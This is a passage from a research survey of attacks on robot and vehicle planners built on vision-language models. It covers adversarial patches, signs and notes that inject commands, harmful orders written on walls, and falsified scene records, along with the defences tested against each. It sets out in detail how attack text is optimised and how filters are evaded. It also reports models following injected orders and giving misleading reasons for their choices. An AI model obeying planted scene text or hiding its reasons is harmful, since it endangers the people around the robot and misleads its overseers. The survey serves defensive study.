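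When a disturbance changed the wording of the explanation, the planned path moved 5.3 times as far as when the wording stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj see this link as a useful warning sign, but it may only mean that a badly damaged image disrupts both the explanation and the path. Darkness changed 39% of the explanations but added just 0.05 metres to the average path error, which was 2.00 metres in clear images. None of these disturbances was an attack, and an attacker could try to design a pattern that moves the path without changing the wording.

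### Training a model to resist patches

Cleaning up the camera image before the model receives it has not helped much. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) notes that compressing or blurring the image gives limited protection against Wang and colleagues' patterns. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard clean-up methods on Alpamayo-R1, and none made a statistically significant difference.

Further training has produced better results. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues built a strong patch to defend against it. OpenVLA represents each movement as tokens, which draw on different parts of the image through attention. The patch pulls that attention onto itself, away from the gripper and the target object, and weakens the match between the image and the instruction.

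The defence uses two copies of the model. The teacher is the original and receives clean images. The student receives disturbed images and learns to respond as the teacher does, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{feat}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} + \lambda_{\text{attn}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} + \lambda_{\text{geo}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}$$

The feature term keeps the student's description of each part of the image close to the teacher's. The attention term makes the movement tokens attend to the same places. The geometry term preserves the relations between parts of the image that matter for the instruction. Only the student's image encoder changes, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

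The table gives failure rates in LIBERO. The older defence, from 2025, also trains the image encoder on patched images, but it matches the encoder's overall output without correcting attention.

| Suite | Original, no patch | Original, patch | Older defence, patch | New defence, no patch | New defence, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.2% | 100% | 90.2% | 14.4% | 17.0% |
| Object | 11.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
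| Goal | 20.8% | 100% | 97.2% | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| Long | 46.2% | 100% | 99.0% | 46.6% | 56.8% |
| Average | 23.2% | 100% | 96.6% | 23.5% | 28.6% |

With the new defence, the patch adds only about five percentage points to the model's normal failure rate. The attention term seems to matter most for this protection. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the failure rate under attack on the Spatial suite rose from 17.0% to 87.5%. Removing the feature term mainly hurt normal performance, raising the failure rate on clean images to 31.6%.

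In tests on a real PiPER arm, with 100 trials per task, the printed patch reduced the original model's average success over three tasks from 72.0% to 23.0%. With the patch in view, average success was 40.7% with the older defence and 65.0% with the new one. Compared with the original model without the patch, success with the new defence under attack was 5 percentage points lower for picking and placing, and 8 points lower for both opening a drawer and stacking.

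For the simulated tests, the researchers recomputed their patch against the defended model, which makes the low failure rates more convincing. However, they kept the same penalties, and an adaptive attacker could design new ones around the defence. On the real arm, the defended model faced the same printed patch as the original model, so the 65.0% is weaker evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows of the defence. In simulation, the defended model failed only 26% to 27% of the time on average against three older patches from other groups. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work any attacks that other groups might design against the defence itself.

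It is also unclear how well this defence would work in the carrot example. OpenVLA generates no trace, and the defence corrects attention when the model chooses its movement. In GraspVLA that could be too late, because the model may already have placed the box around the knife. The training would probably also have to correct attention while the model generates the trace. Zhang and colleagues add that models such as GraspVLA and InstructVLA, which generate continuous movements by gradually refining random noise, would need their own version of the attention term.

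## Commands written on signs and labels in the scene

Scene-text injection means placing written commands in the environment for the agent's camera to read. For example, an attacker could leave a card beside the carrot with a written order to take the knife instead. The attacker does not need to compute a pattern or have access to the model's parameters. Scene-text injection is a physical form of prompt injection, an attack best known from chatbots and web agents. In those systems, someone hides an instruction in a web page or document, and the model follows it as if the user had typed it.

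The attack is possible because of how a vision-language model combines its inputs. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the model as

$$y = f_l(f_v(O), f_t(p))$$

where $f_v$ turns the camera image $O$ into vectors, $f_t$ does the same for the text prompt $p$, and the language model $f_l$ generates the output $y$ from both. The two sets of vectors share one space. Nothing in the formula records which words came from the user and which came from a card on the table.

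A small trial in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models take into account whom a written order is addressed to, but not whom it came from. The researchers gave four chatbots a name and a question about a street scene, then added a written order to the image. All four followed an order addressed to their own name and ignored one addressed to a different name. Two of the four followed an order addressed to nobody.

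A robot in a public place has to obey some of the signs it sees, whereas a web agent can, in principle, treat everything on a page as information because its orders come from its user. A car has to stop at a stop sign, and at roadworks it may have to follow a flagger, a worker who directs traffic with a hand-held sign and isn't registered with the car in advance. Self-driving cars already have trouble with flaggers, as Burbano and colleagues point out, so training them to ignore strangers' signs would make this worse. In slides for a talk on *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) add that legitimate signs are hard to tell from false ones and that some signs move, which rules out a simple map of approved signs.

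### How CHAI chooses a sign

A plain sign often fails. In one test, a driving model facing pedestrians on a crossing still chose to stop when the image included a sign with a one-word order to move. It chose to go when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the word. CHAI therefore searches over wording and appearance together:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(p, g(O_i, \pi)) = y_i^*\right]$$

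Here $\pi$ is a choice of wording and appearance for the sign, $g$ adds the sign to the camera image $O_i$, and $y_i^*$ is the output the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the model outputs $y_i^*$ and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over many images because the attacker knows the general scene but not exactly what the camera will see.

In the first stage of the search, a language model proposes short phrases and uses the target's responses to propose more, until it has a short list. In the second, a sampling method tries these phrases in different colours and concentrates on the combinations that work. The attacker must know the robot's task and prompt and be able to query the same model, but doesn't need its parameters. This explains why the surveys disagree about how much access CHAI requires. The main attack is black-box, and a version that used an open model's internals worked about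 as well.

Wording mattered more than colours when GPT-4o chose a landing site. Phrases from the short list in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours. Optimising both wording and colours raised the rate to 72.8%.

### Drones, driving and a small robot car

Burbano and colleagues tested CHAI on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing, and the attacker's sign was on the crowded one. In the second, a model answered the chain of questions used by DriveLM, a driving system, and then chose an action such as braking. In the third, a drone was looking for a particular police car, and the attacker put a label on an ordinary car that misnamed it but gave no order. The "no sign" column shows how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer on the new images when there was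 no sign.

| Task | Model | No sign | Sign, images used in the search | Sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Drone landing | InternVL2.5 8B | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Aerial tracking | InternVL2.5 8B | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

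With GPT-4o, nearly all of the effect is due to the sign. InternVL made the attacker's choice in a third of the driving images even with no sign present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points there. The introduction to the latest version of the paper still gives 95.5% for tracking, but no result in the paper's tables is higher than 92.5%.

Signs designed for many images also worked well on new images, at least with GPT-4o. A sign tailored to a single landing image had a higher success rate on that image, 84.4%, but its rate fell to 48.4% on others.

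These tests used separate still images, but the researchers also flew a simulated drone through full landings, with the altitude, angle and lighting changing as it descended. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, while a sign on the debris-covered roof led it to land there in 92% of runs.

A physical test used a small robot car with another vehicle parked in front of it, so the correct command was to stop. Each model gave commands for photographs taken in different positions and lighting, some with a printed sign on the parked vehicle or beside it. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside it. InternVL did so in 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1% of cases, respectively. These rates measure the models' commands, not collisions.

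The injected order was easy to see in GPT-4o's stated reasoning for the small car. The model described the vehicle and its sign, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then cited the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward". In the simulated landing, it chose the roof with the sign because the other one looked empty but nothing explicitly indicated that it was safe. The reasoning in the driving test was more misleading. With pedestrians on the crossing, the model chose to turn left and attributed this to the traffic signal and road markings, which would give a reader no reason to suspect a planted sign.

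Burbano and colleagues also tested a computed pattern on the landing task, using a third model, LLaVA-1.6. The pattern succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. The comparison with written commands is loose because the model was different, but it suggests that words are a more practical way to redirect a planner that reads text well.

### Weather, distance and language

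A simulated rain filter had no consistent effect on CHAI's success rate. With GPT-4o, the rate stayed at about 72% for landing and fell from 91.0% to 80.1% for tracking. With InternVL, it rose by about 10 percentage points on both tasks.

Ling and colleagues studied physical conditions more closely and assumed that the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. They tested ten models in simulators and six of them on a real ground vehicle, where their signs succeeded 80% to 98% of the time. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's target word appeared in the model's output, which is a looser standard than requiring the vehicle to complete a different journey. The table shows three of the six models.

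| Condition on the real vehicle | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 98% | 100% | 61% |
| Night | 95% | 97% | 55% |
| Sign 1 metre away | 93% | 99% | 81% |
| Sign 5 metres away | 36% | 28% | 5% |
| Sign seen head-on | 93% | 98% | 67% |
| Sign seen at 60 degrees | 12% | 31% | 3% |

Darkness hardly affected how often the models followed the sign, but distance and viewing angle did. At 60 degrees, none of the six models followed it more than 31% of the time, although Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to viewing angle in the real world. Distance hinders the attacker less than it appears from the table, because a vehicle gets a clearer view of a sign as it approaches.

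An attacker might write in a language that people nearby can't read. Burbano and colleagues show GPT-4o following signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, but give no success rates. Ling and colleagues found that the effect of language depends on the model. GPT-4o followed English signs 95% of the time and Chinese, French and Spanish ones 87% to 88% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo followed English signs 98% of the time, but signs in the other three languages only 19% to 24% of the time.

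### Notes on a sorting table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) ran the tests closest to a card beside the carrot in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed a real robot workspace from above, with three coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note in a fixed position. Each model received a photograph and a command to put a fruit in the blue basket. It returned an item, a basket, a list of steps and a brief reason, but no robot arm carried out the plans.

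The researchers wrote 20 attack notes of four kinds and one harmless note as a control. Testing each note with three table layouts, three versions of the command, three models and ten repeats gave 5,670 trials. An attack counted as successful if the plan included the item and basket specified in the note.

| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic label for a basket or area | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
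| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Order claiming official authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Direct contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Harmless note | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The average over all 20 notes understates the danger, since an attacker would choose the note that works best. One note that claimed official authority succeeded 80% of the time on average across the three models. Another, similar to the carrot and knife example, ordered the planner to pick up a different item. It worked every time on Gemini with two of the three commands, but never on GPT-4o or Qwen.

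The notes succeeded more often when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule (31.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 41.2% on Gemini) than when the command was least detailed (19.2% and 21.3%). Notes with a new sorting rule worked only when the command spelled out the whole rule, probably because the note then had a rule to replace.

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's stated reason mentioned the note. Gemini, for example, restated the task correctly and then explained that an operator's order had overridden it. Samarakoon and colleagues call this conscious compliance. That term is too strong, because the required answer format put the reason last, after the item, basket and steps, so the model had already written its choice when it explained it. The mentions therefore don't show that the stated reason led to the choice, though a monitor could have caught these attacks by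 reading the explanations.

The researchers attribute Qwen's low rate mainly to inattention, and warn that a more noticeable note might work better. Their counts only partly support this explanation. Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks, or about 345 trials, and followed it in only 90. So when Qwen mentioned a note, it rejected it about four times out of five, compared with about two in five for Gemini and just under one in four for GPT-4o. Qwen mentioned notes less often than the other two, but it also seems to have been better at refusing them.

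Samarakoon and colleagues then tested three defences. The first was an added instruction to ignore any orders in the scene. The second was a separate call to the same model, which compared the plan with the original command and could correct the plan. The third used text-recognition software to find writing in the image and cover it before the image reached the planner.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
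|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore scene text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As before, the averages don't show that some failures were complete. Even when told to ignore scene text, GPT-4o followed two of the notes in every trial where the command spelled out the sorting rule.

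None of the defences reduced performance on the ordinary sorting task, but that task never required the robot to read anything. A robot that fetches medicine, for example, has to read the label on the bottle. Ling and colleagues compared strict and loose versions of two of these defences and found a trade-off. Covering all text gave the strongest protection but also removed useful signs. Covering only suspicious keywords left more of the useful text visible but let more attacks through, because an injected order can consist of ordinary words.

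### Harmful orders on the wall

In the carrot example, the injected order competes with an instruction from the user. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a robot with no instruction finds a harmful order written in a room, which they call an indirect environmental jailbreak. Their automated system writes a short order, tests it on a stand-in model, revises it and suggests where to put it. They added the text digitally to images from AI2-THOR, a household simulator, and did not test a real robot. They tested 3,957 harmful tasks, such as destroying objects or injuring living things.

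The tests also covered denial of service, in which the user gives a harmless task and text in the room is meant to stop the robot from doing it. The last two columns of the table show how often the model successfully planned that task.

| Model | Followed the harmful order | Planned the user's task, no attack | Planned the user's task, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 75% | 60% | 14% |
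| GPT-4o | 59% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 25% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5 | 30% | 23% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 22% | 14% |

Qwen's high rate may partly reflect the method, since the stand-in model came from the same family. The position of the text made almost no difference, with success ranging from 73.6% on a wall to 75.2% on the ground.

Without any rewriting, the same harmful orders succeeded 29% of the time as direct instructions and 57% of the time as text in the room. Li, Kang and colleagues conclude that the models don't "think twice" about instructions from their surroundings. That may be right, and safety training may well concentrate on what users type. But the robot had no other task in this test, so the result doesn't show how often such an order would override a user's request. The denial-of-service test does include a competing request,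 but it measures only whether the robot fails to carry it out.

Two existing safety defences helped only a little. Qwen3Guard, a model that screens for harmful content, reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 52%, and a defence called SAP reduced it to 65%. Qwen3Guard worked much better against orders the system had not rewritten, reducing their success rate from 57% to 18%. Such a filter would probably be even less useful in the carrot example, because a request to pick up a knife is normal in a kitchen.

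### When one robot in a team reads the sign

A sign that only one robot can see may affect its teammates if a single model plans for all of them. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini controlling up to three simulated robots in a kitchen. The system could not read text in images, so the researchers added the attacker's words directly to a robot's list of observations. The reported success rates are therefore an upper bound for a real sign, which a robot might misread or miss.

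Nagaraja and colleagues compared two attacks with a single robot. One was to break a mug and an egg, and the other was to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. Across three styles of wording, the robot completed 63% of the steps in the first attack and 15% in the second. When the same words were in the user's instruction instead, it completed 35% to 60% of the steps in the knife attack. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that observations reach only the module that chooses actions, while a separate planning module keeps the robot on its real task. This can't be the whole explanation, because the planning module did turn injected observations into subtasks in later tests.

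In the team tests, one call to the model chose the next action for every robot. When only the first robot, Alice, observed the attacker's text, the second robot, Bob, carried out part of the attack in all five runs, but Alice never did so when only Bob observed the text. In a team of three, text observed only by the first robot affected each of the others in three of five runs, while text observed only by the last robot affected neither of the others.

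Nagaraja and colleagues explain that the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it reaches Bob's observations. But the prompt contains both robots' observations before the model writes any action, so this explanation can't be right as stated. The model may instead tend to give the extra job to a robot later in the list. Even when both robots observed the text, Bob performed three times as many of the attacker's actions as Alice. The experiment used one model, one kitchen and five runs per condition, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the order of robots in a prompt for protection.

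The researchers defended against this by making a separate model call for each robot, so that Bob's call no longer contained Alice's observations. In a direct comparison, the share of runs in which Bob joined the attack fell from 60% to 0%, but Alice still followed the text. The change also requires more model calls, and the robots share less information.

Running the robots in separate calls doesn't isolate them completely, because they still share a memory. A message that tied the attack to Bob's own task entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's reasoning in four. Bob acted on it in only one run, after finishing the real task. In most runs, Bob did the correct work for reasons the attacker had supplied. Its movements would look normal to someone watching, even though its reasoning referred to a danger it had never observed.

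### Filtering labels and authenticating missions

A robot that takes its orders from labels cannot be protected by covering up all text. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) simulated a wheeled robot that reads a label on an object, passes the words to a language model and drives to the zone they name. The attacker's labels named the correct zone and then added an order to go to another. Dorzhiev tried three such labels on five models, with 100 runs each. Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Gemma 3n followed all three every time. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B never followed a plain contradiction, but always followed labels that imitated the formatting of system messages. The models ran on nearly deterministic settings, so 100 runs of one label provide little more information than a few would. The results still show that a larger model is not necessarily safer.

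Dorzhiev's defence is a two-stage text filter. Fixed rules check for signs of an injected order, and a second language model judges some of the doubtful cases. The filter stopped every known type of attack and blocked none of 20 ordinary commands. Against 19 disguised messages, it failed in 10.2% of trials. All the failures came from two messages, which got through in 30 and 28 of their 30 trials. An attacker needs only one such message. In every failure, the fixed rules had passed the message as harmless, so the second model never examined it.

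A filter has to infer an author's intentions from the wording. Authentication avoids this by accepting orders only from known sources. Burbano and colleagues think this can work in a closed setting such as a household, but not on a public street or in a disaster zone, where a robot may have to take orders from strangers. They argue that a robot should instead judge whether an order suits its situation and mission, but they didn't build or test such a system.

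*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that is taking medicine to one nurses' station when it sees a notice that the station has closed and that packages should go to another. The notice might be genuine, malicious or out of date. Driving to the other station is physically safe, so a check for collisions or speed would allow it, even though nobody with authority has approved the change.

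Their system keeps the orders separate from what the robot reads. Before the robot starts, an operator digitally signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times. The software labels each later piece of information with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor or the camera. Text from the camera can inform the plan, but cannot change the destination or the object. The language model may propose any action $a$, but the robot carries it out only if

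$$S(s, a) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad a \in \Pi_M(s, t)$$

where $s$ is the current state, $t$ the time, $S$ a separate safety check and $\Pi_M$ the set of actions that the signed mission $M$ allows.

In 240 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B as planners, the models followed an injected change of mission 109 times, and the system rejected all 109 resulting actions. This is expected, because a fixed rule compares each action with the signed mission, regardless of how the injected text is worded. The trials used no simulator or robot, so they don't show how often the system would block useful actions. If the nurses' station really has closed, the robot has to wait for an operator to sign a new mission. A car can't get a new signature at every set of roadworks, so its mission would have to allow for flaggers in advance, and the car would still need a way to recognise a real one.

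The method works well in the carrot example because the signed mission specifies the carrot. The system would reject a plan to pick up the knife, whatever command was written on the card on the table. But this protection depends on the robot identifying the objects correctly. If it mistakes the knife for the carrot, the proposed action will still specify the carrot, and the check will approve it.

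## False facts about the scene

An attacker who can't change a robot's signed mission can instead falsify its information about the scene. Unlike a sign that gives an order, false information contains no instruction for the planner to obey or refuse, and the planner reasons correctly from a false premise.

Suppose an attacker swaps the carrot and knife labels in the scene state. As in any grounding attack, the trace still matches the instruction, and here the movement matches the trace too. A filter for commands or harmful words would find neither, and the plan would pass an automated check against the same scene state.

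Liu, Guo and colleagues call this a failure of fact integrity, as opposed to instruction integrity. The attacker does not have to tell the robot to go to the wrong place, because the planner works out the wrong destination itself. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in robots that predict how a scene will develop before they act. Their predictions can look consistent with one another even when the starting state is false.

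A false fact has to fit the task, though. *HEAL* (2025) studied language-model planners without an attacker, and changed the task or the scene so that the two no longer matched. In nearly all the models, a direct contradiction between task and scene produced the highest rate of invented objects. If an attacker deleted the carrot from the record, the planner might therefore invent one. Swapping the labels is more predictable because it leaves the planner a "carrot" to pick up.

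Dorzhiev tested a simple false fact using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The robot's software turned the readings into a written description of which of eight directions were clear, and gave it to the planner, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A false obstacle in front made the robot turn left. It stopped when there were false obstacles on every side, or on every side except the front. The attack worked in all 90 runs, but these were 30 repeats each of three patterns, with nearly deterministic settings.

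Dorzhiev expected this result because the planner had no second source to check the description against. The attacker needs access to the robot's internal messages. Someone with that access could also send movement commands directly, but false readings are harder to notice because, in the logs, the robot appears to be reacting sensibly to obstacles.

### Rewriting the scene state

*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of attack in much more detail and calls it environment state-text injection (ESTI). All seven people who wrote the survey that distinguishes fact integrity from instruction integrity also worked on this paper, so the survey is not independent evidence of the attack's importance.

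In their setup, a language model plans from the instruction and a written scene state:

$$S = \langle S_{\text{obj}}, S_{\text{rel}}, S_{\text{aff}}, S_{\text{fb}} \rangle \qquad A = \pi(I, S)$$

$S_{\text{obj}}$ lists the objects and their properties, and $S_{\text{rel}}$ lists the relations between them. $S_{\text{aff}}$ contains affordances (what the robot can do with each object) and rules about the order of steps. $S_{\text{fb}}$ is feedback on earlier actions. The planner $\pi$ turns the instruction $I$ and the state $S$ into a plan $A$, which separate software carries out.

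False records in different parts of the state can have different effects. The table applies this to the carrot example.

| Part of the state | False record | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The knife has the label "carrot" | The robot picks up the knife |
| Relations | The carrot's bowl is in the wrong place | The robot puts the carrot in the wrong place |
| Affordances and rules | The knife has to leave the table first | The robot picks up the knife before the carrot |
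| Feedback | The last grasp failed | The robot repeats a step it has already completed |

The attacker chooses a goal in advance and may change only the records that bear on it. The instruction, the hidden prompt, the model, the software that carries out the plan and the physical objects are all off limits. The altered state $S'$ must also satisfy

$$\text{Schema}(S') = \text{Schema}(S), \quad \text{Ent}(S') \subseteq \text{Ent}(S), \quad \text{Act}(S') \subseteq \text{Act}(\mathcal{E})$$

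A changed record keeps the same format, mentions no new objects, and includes only actions that the environment $\mathcal{E}$ supports. If the attacker changes several records, those records must agree with one another.

The attacker also may not insert a competing instruction. Rules about the order of steps come close to breaking this restriction, because a record stating that the knife has to leave the table first works much like an instruction. The published success rates combine all kinds of record, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from such rules and how much from plain descriptions.

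Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can already alter the state. They suggest that manipulated perception, a corrupted map or false feedback could make this possible, but don't demonstrate any of them. Their results therefore measure the effects of a false state, but not how hard it is to create one.

### Success in the plan and success in the world

The researchers tested the attack in three environments. In ProgPrompt, the planner writes short programs for a simulated household. In VoxPoser, it produces three-dimensional maps that guide a simulated robot arm. The third environment was AI2-THOR, the household simulator used in the tests that put harmful orders on walls.

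They counted only the trials in which the agent did the user's task correctly without an attack, and calculated two rates:

$$\text{plan success} = \frac{N_{\text{plan}}}{N_{\text{clean}}} \qquad \text{world success} = \frac{N_{\text{world}}}{N_{\text{clean}}}$$

$N_{\text{clean}}$ is the number of those trials, $N_{\text{plan}}$ is the number in which the plan adopted the attacker's goal, and $N_{\text{world}}$ is the number in which the simulated scene ended up as the attacker wanted. The percentages imply that each row of the table is based on between 38 and 105 counted trials.

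For comparison, the researchers also wrote the attacker's goal as a command and placed it in the same part of the planner's input.

| Planner | Environment | User's task, no attack | Command, plan success | False facts, plan success | False facts, world success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgPrompt | 45.3% | 66.2% | 100.0% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VoxPoser | 25.3% | 86.8% | 97.4% | 42.1% |
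| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI2-THOR | 69.3% | 88.5% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | ProgPrompt | 36.7% | 50.9% | 98.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | VoxPoser | 38.7% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | AI2-THOR | 70.0% | 6.7% | 47.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | ProgPrompt | 30.0% | 28.9% | 91.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | VoxPoser | 41.3% | 67.7% | 100.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | AI2-THOR | 68.7% | 5.8% | 100.0% | 50.5% |

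In eight of the nine rows, the planner adopted the attacker's goal more than 90% of the time. The attacker got the intended physical result only 34% to 64% of the time.

Qwen's results in AI2-THOR show most clearly why facts and commands need separate treatment. Qwen almost never followed a command placed in the scene state, but it accepted the false facts every time. GPT-5.6-luna resisted commands about as well there but accepted the false facts in almost half of the trials. A model that has learned to ignore commands from untrusted sources can still be vulnerable to false facts, because it can't plan without using the scene state.

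Liu, Wang and colleagues report that ESTI improves on other attacks by up to 89.32 percentage points in the plan and 43.69 in the world. Both figures come from that same Qwen row and compare ESTI with the strongest of five other attacks (the command, an adversarial suffix and three versions of BadRobot). The typical advantage is smaller. With DeepSeek, ESTI beat the command by an average of 18.63 points in the plan (99.12% against 80.49%) and 11.13 in the world (45.75% against 34.62%). With Qwen in VoxPoser, ESTI's lead in the world over the strongest other attack was 1.6 points, or one trial out of 62.

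The command may have performed worse in ProgPrompt partly because its format confused the planner. The researchers also ran each task with harmless text that matched the length and style of each attack. With DeepSeek in ProgPrompt, harmless text in the style of the command cut success on the user's task from 45.3% to 18.0%, while text in ESTI's style barely changed it (46.0%).

### Why many accepted plans fail

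The researchers had already excluded goals that required missing objects or unsupported actions, but a plan could still fail because an object was out of reach, a condition for an action didn't hold, or the planner left out a step. The researchers don't say how many failures each cause produced, so it isn't clear which matters most. Gong and colleagues also say that the real effect of attacks on robots in general depends on whether the altered meaning leads to behaviour the robot can carry out.

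The choice of planner affected plan success much more than world success. Average plan success ranged from 79.1% for GPT-5.6-luna to 99.1% for DeepSeek, while average world success stayed between 45.8% and 47.8% for all three planners. GPT-5.6-luna accepted fewer false facts, but when it did accept them, its plans worked more often. In AI2-THOR, 72% of its accepted plans succeeded, compared with 48% of DeepSeek's.

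This gap shouldn't be counted as protection. Even without an attack, the agents complete only 25% to 70% of their users' tasks, so some of the attacker's plans probably fail for the same reasons. A more capable robot would probably carry out more of them. A failed plan can also do damage, for example if the robot picks up the knife and drops it halfway to the place the attacker chose.

### What makes a false record convincing

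In another experiment, the researchers removed parts of the attack one at a time. The rates for the full attack match those for DeepSeek in AI2-THOR.

| Version of the attack | Plan success | World success |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Without refreshing object identifiers just before the attack | 98.1% | 44.2% |
| Without making the altered records agree | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Without matching the false fact to a suitable record | 12.5% | 6.7% |

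False facts evidently work when they look like the records the planner normally uses, and they are not always more persuasive than commands. In the same environment, DeepSeek followed the plain command 88.5% of the time, far more often than it accepted a false fact in an unsuitable record. The drop to 37.5% suggests that contradictions in the scene state give some protection, although an attacker who can alter every relevant record can avoid them.

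A successful false fact may also change the plan less than a command does. With DeepSeek in ProgPrompt, the score for how far the sequence of actions moved from the normal one was 3.01 for ESTI and 4.59 for the command, even though ESTI achieved the attacker's goal more often. In one ESTI example, the agent picks up a tomato instead of bread but otherwise acts sensibly, so someone looking for erratic behaviour could easily miss the attack.

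The researchers also tried the attack on a humanoid robot whose task was to walk a set route once and return to the start. When given a false scene state, it left the route partway and walked towards a computer. The robot's planner received no camera images, so the researchers typed in the state by hand for both the normal run and the attack. The trial shows that false text can redirect a physical robot, but the attack didn't go through the robot's perception, and the researchers report no success rate.

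Liu, Wang and colleagues propose recording where each part of the state came from, comparing readings from different sensors and checking actions as the robot carries them out. They did not test these or any other defences.

### Stickers that name the wrong object

An attacker without access to the robot's software might still be able to falsify the scene state through the camera. The drone test with a misnamed police car used this idea. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, May 2026) applied it to a simulated household robot that has to find, pick up and deliver an object.

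The sticker in this attack just names the object that the user wants, such as "cup", rather than giving an order. The attack exploits CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. Because CLIP represents images and words in the same space, writing in an image can count as evidence of what the image shows. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, handwritten labels reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 vision-language models in the SCAM benchmark.

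In the simulated robot, a detector draws boxes around objects, and CLIP compares each box with the name of the goal. The software labels an object as the goal if

$$\cos(E_v(\text{image in box}), E_t(\text{goal name})) > 0.28$$

where $E_v$ and $E_t$ turn the image and the words into vectors, and the cosine measures how closely they align. In normal scenes, other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25 and the real goal scored 0.28 to 0.30. A sticker with the goal's name scored in the same range as the goal, so raising the threshold enough to exclude the sticker would exclude the goal too.

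The robot then stores the label in a three-dimensional map made of 5-centimetre cubes. The map keeps the label after the sticker leaves the camera's view, and the planner uses the label without rechecking it. In several episodes, the robot saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds, and then returned to pick it up. These episodes show that the false label lasted, but the sticker was back in view by the time the robot grasped it, so the study didn't test what would have happened if someone had removed the sticker in the meantime.

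Stored errors can also cause failures without an attacker. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) describes a planner for manufacturing whose stored model of the scene "memorizes" perception errors and can't correct them. If the vision software merges two red cubes into one block, the robot can no longer follow an instruction to pick up one of the cubes.

#### Results and limits

The robot performed so poorly even without the sticker that most of the benchmark was unusable. It completed 10 of 1,199 episodes and failed only at the final placement in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu tested the sticker in those 59 episodes, placing it on a visible surface that the robot would reach before the real goal.

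| Episodes | Number | Robot picked up something other than the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without an attack | 10 | 7 (70.0%) |
| Failed only at placement without an attack | 49 | 33 (67.3%) |
| All | 59 | 40 (67.8%) |

Iranmanesh and Liu consider 67.8% exact for the benchmark, because they tested every suitable episode in it. As an estimate for other homes and tasks, it is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 78%. In the 19 failures, the sticker never scored above the threshold. They attribute this to viewing angle, obstructions and how much of the sticker was visible inside the box.

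In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself, which spoils the task but is less dangerous than picking up a harmful object. In the other three, a knife stood in front of the sticker, and CLIP labeled the knife with the word on the sticker. A sticker reading "carrot" behind a knife might therefore produce the swap in the running example, although three episodes are too few to estimate how often.

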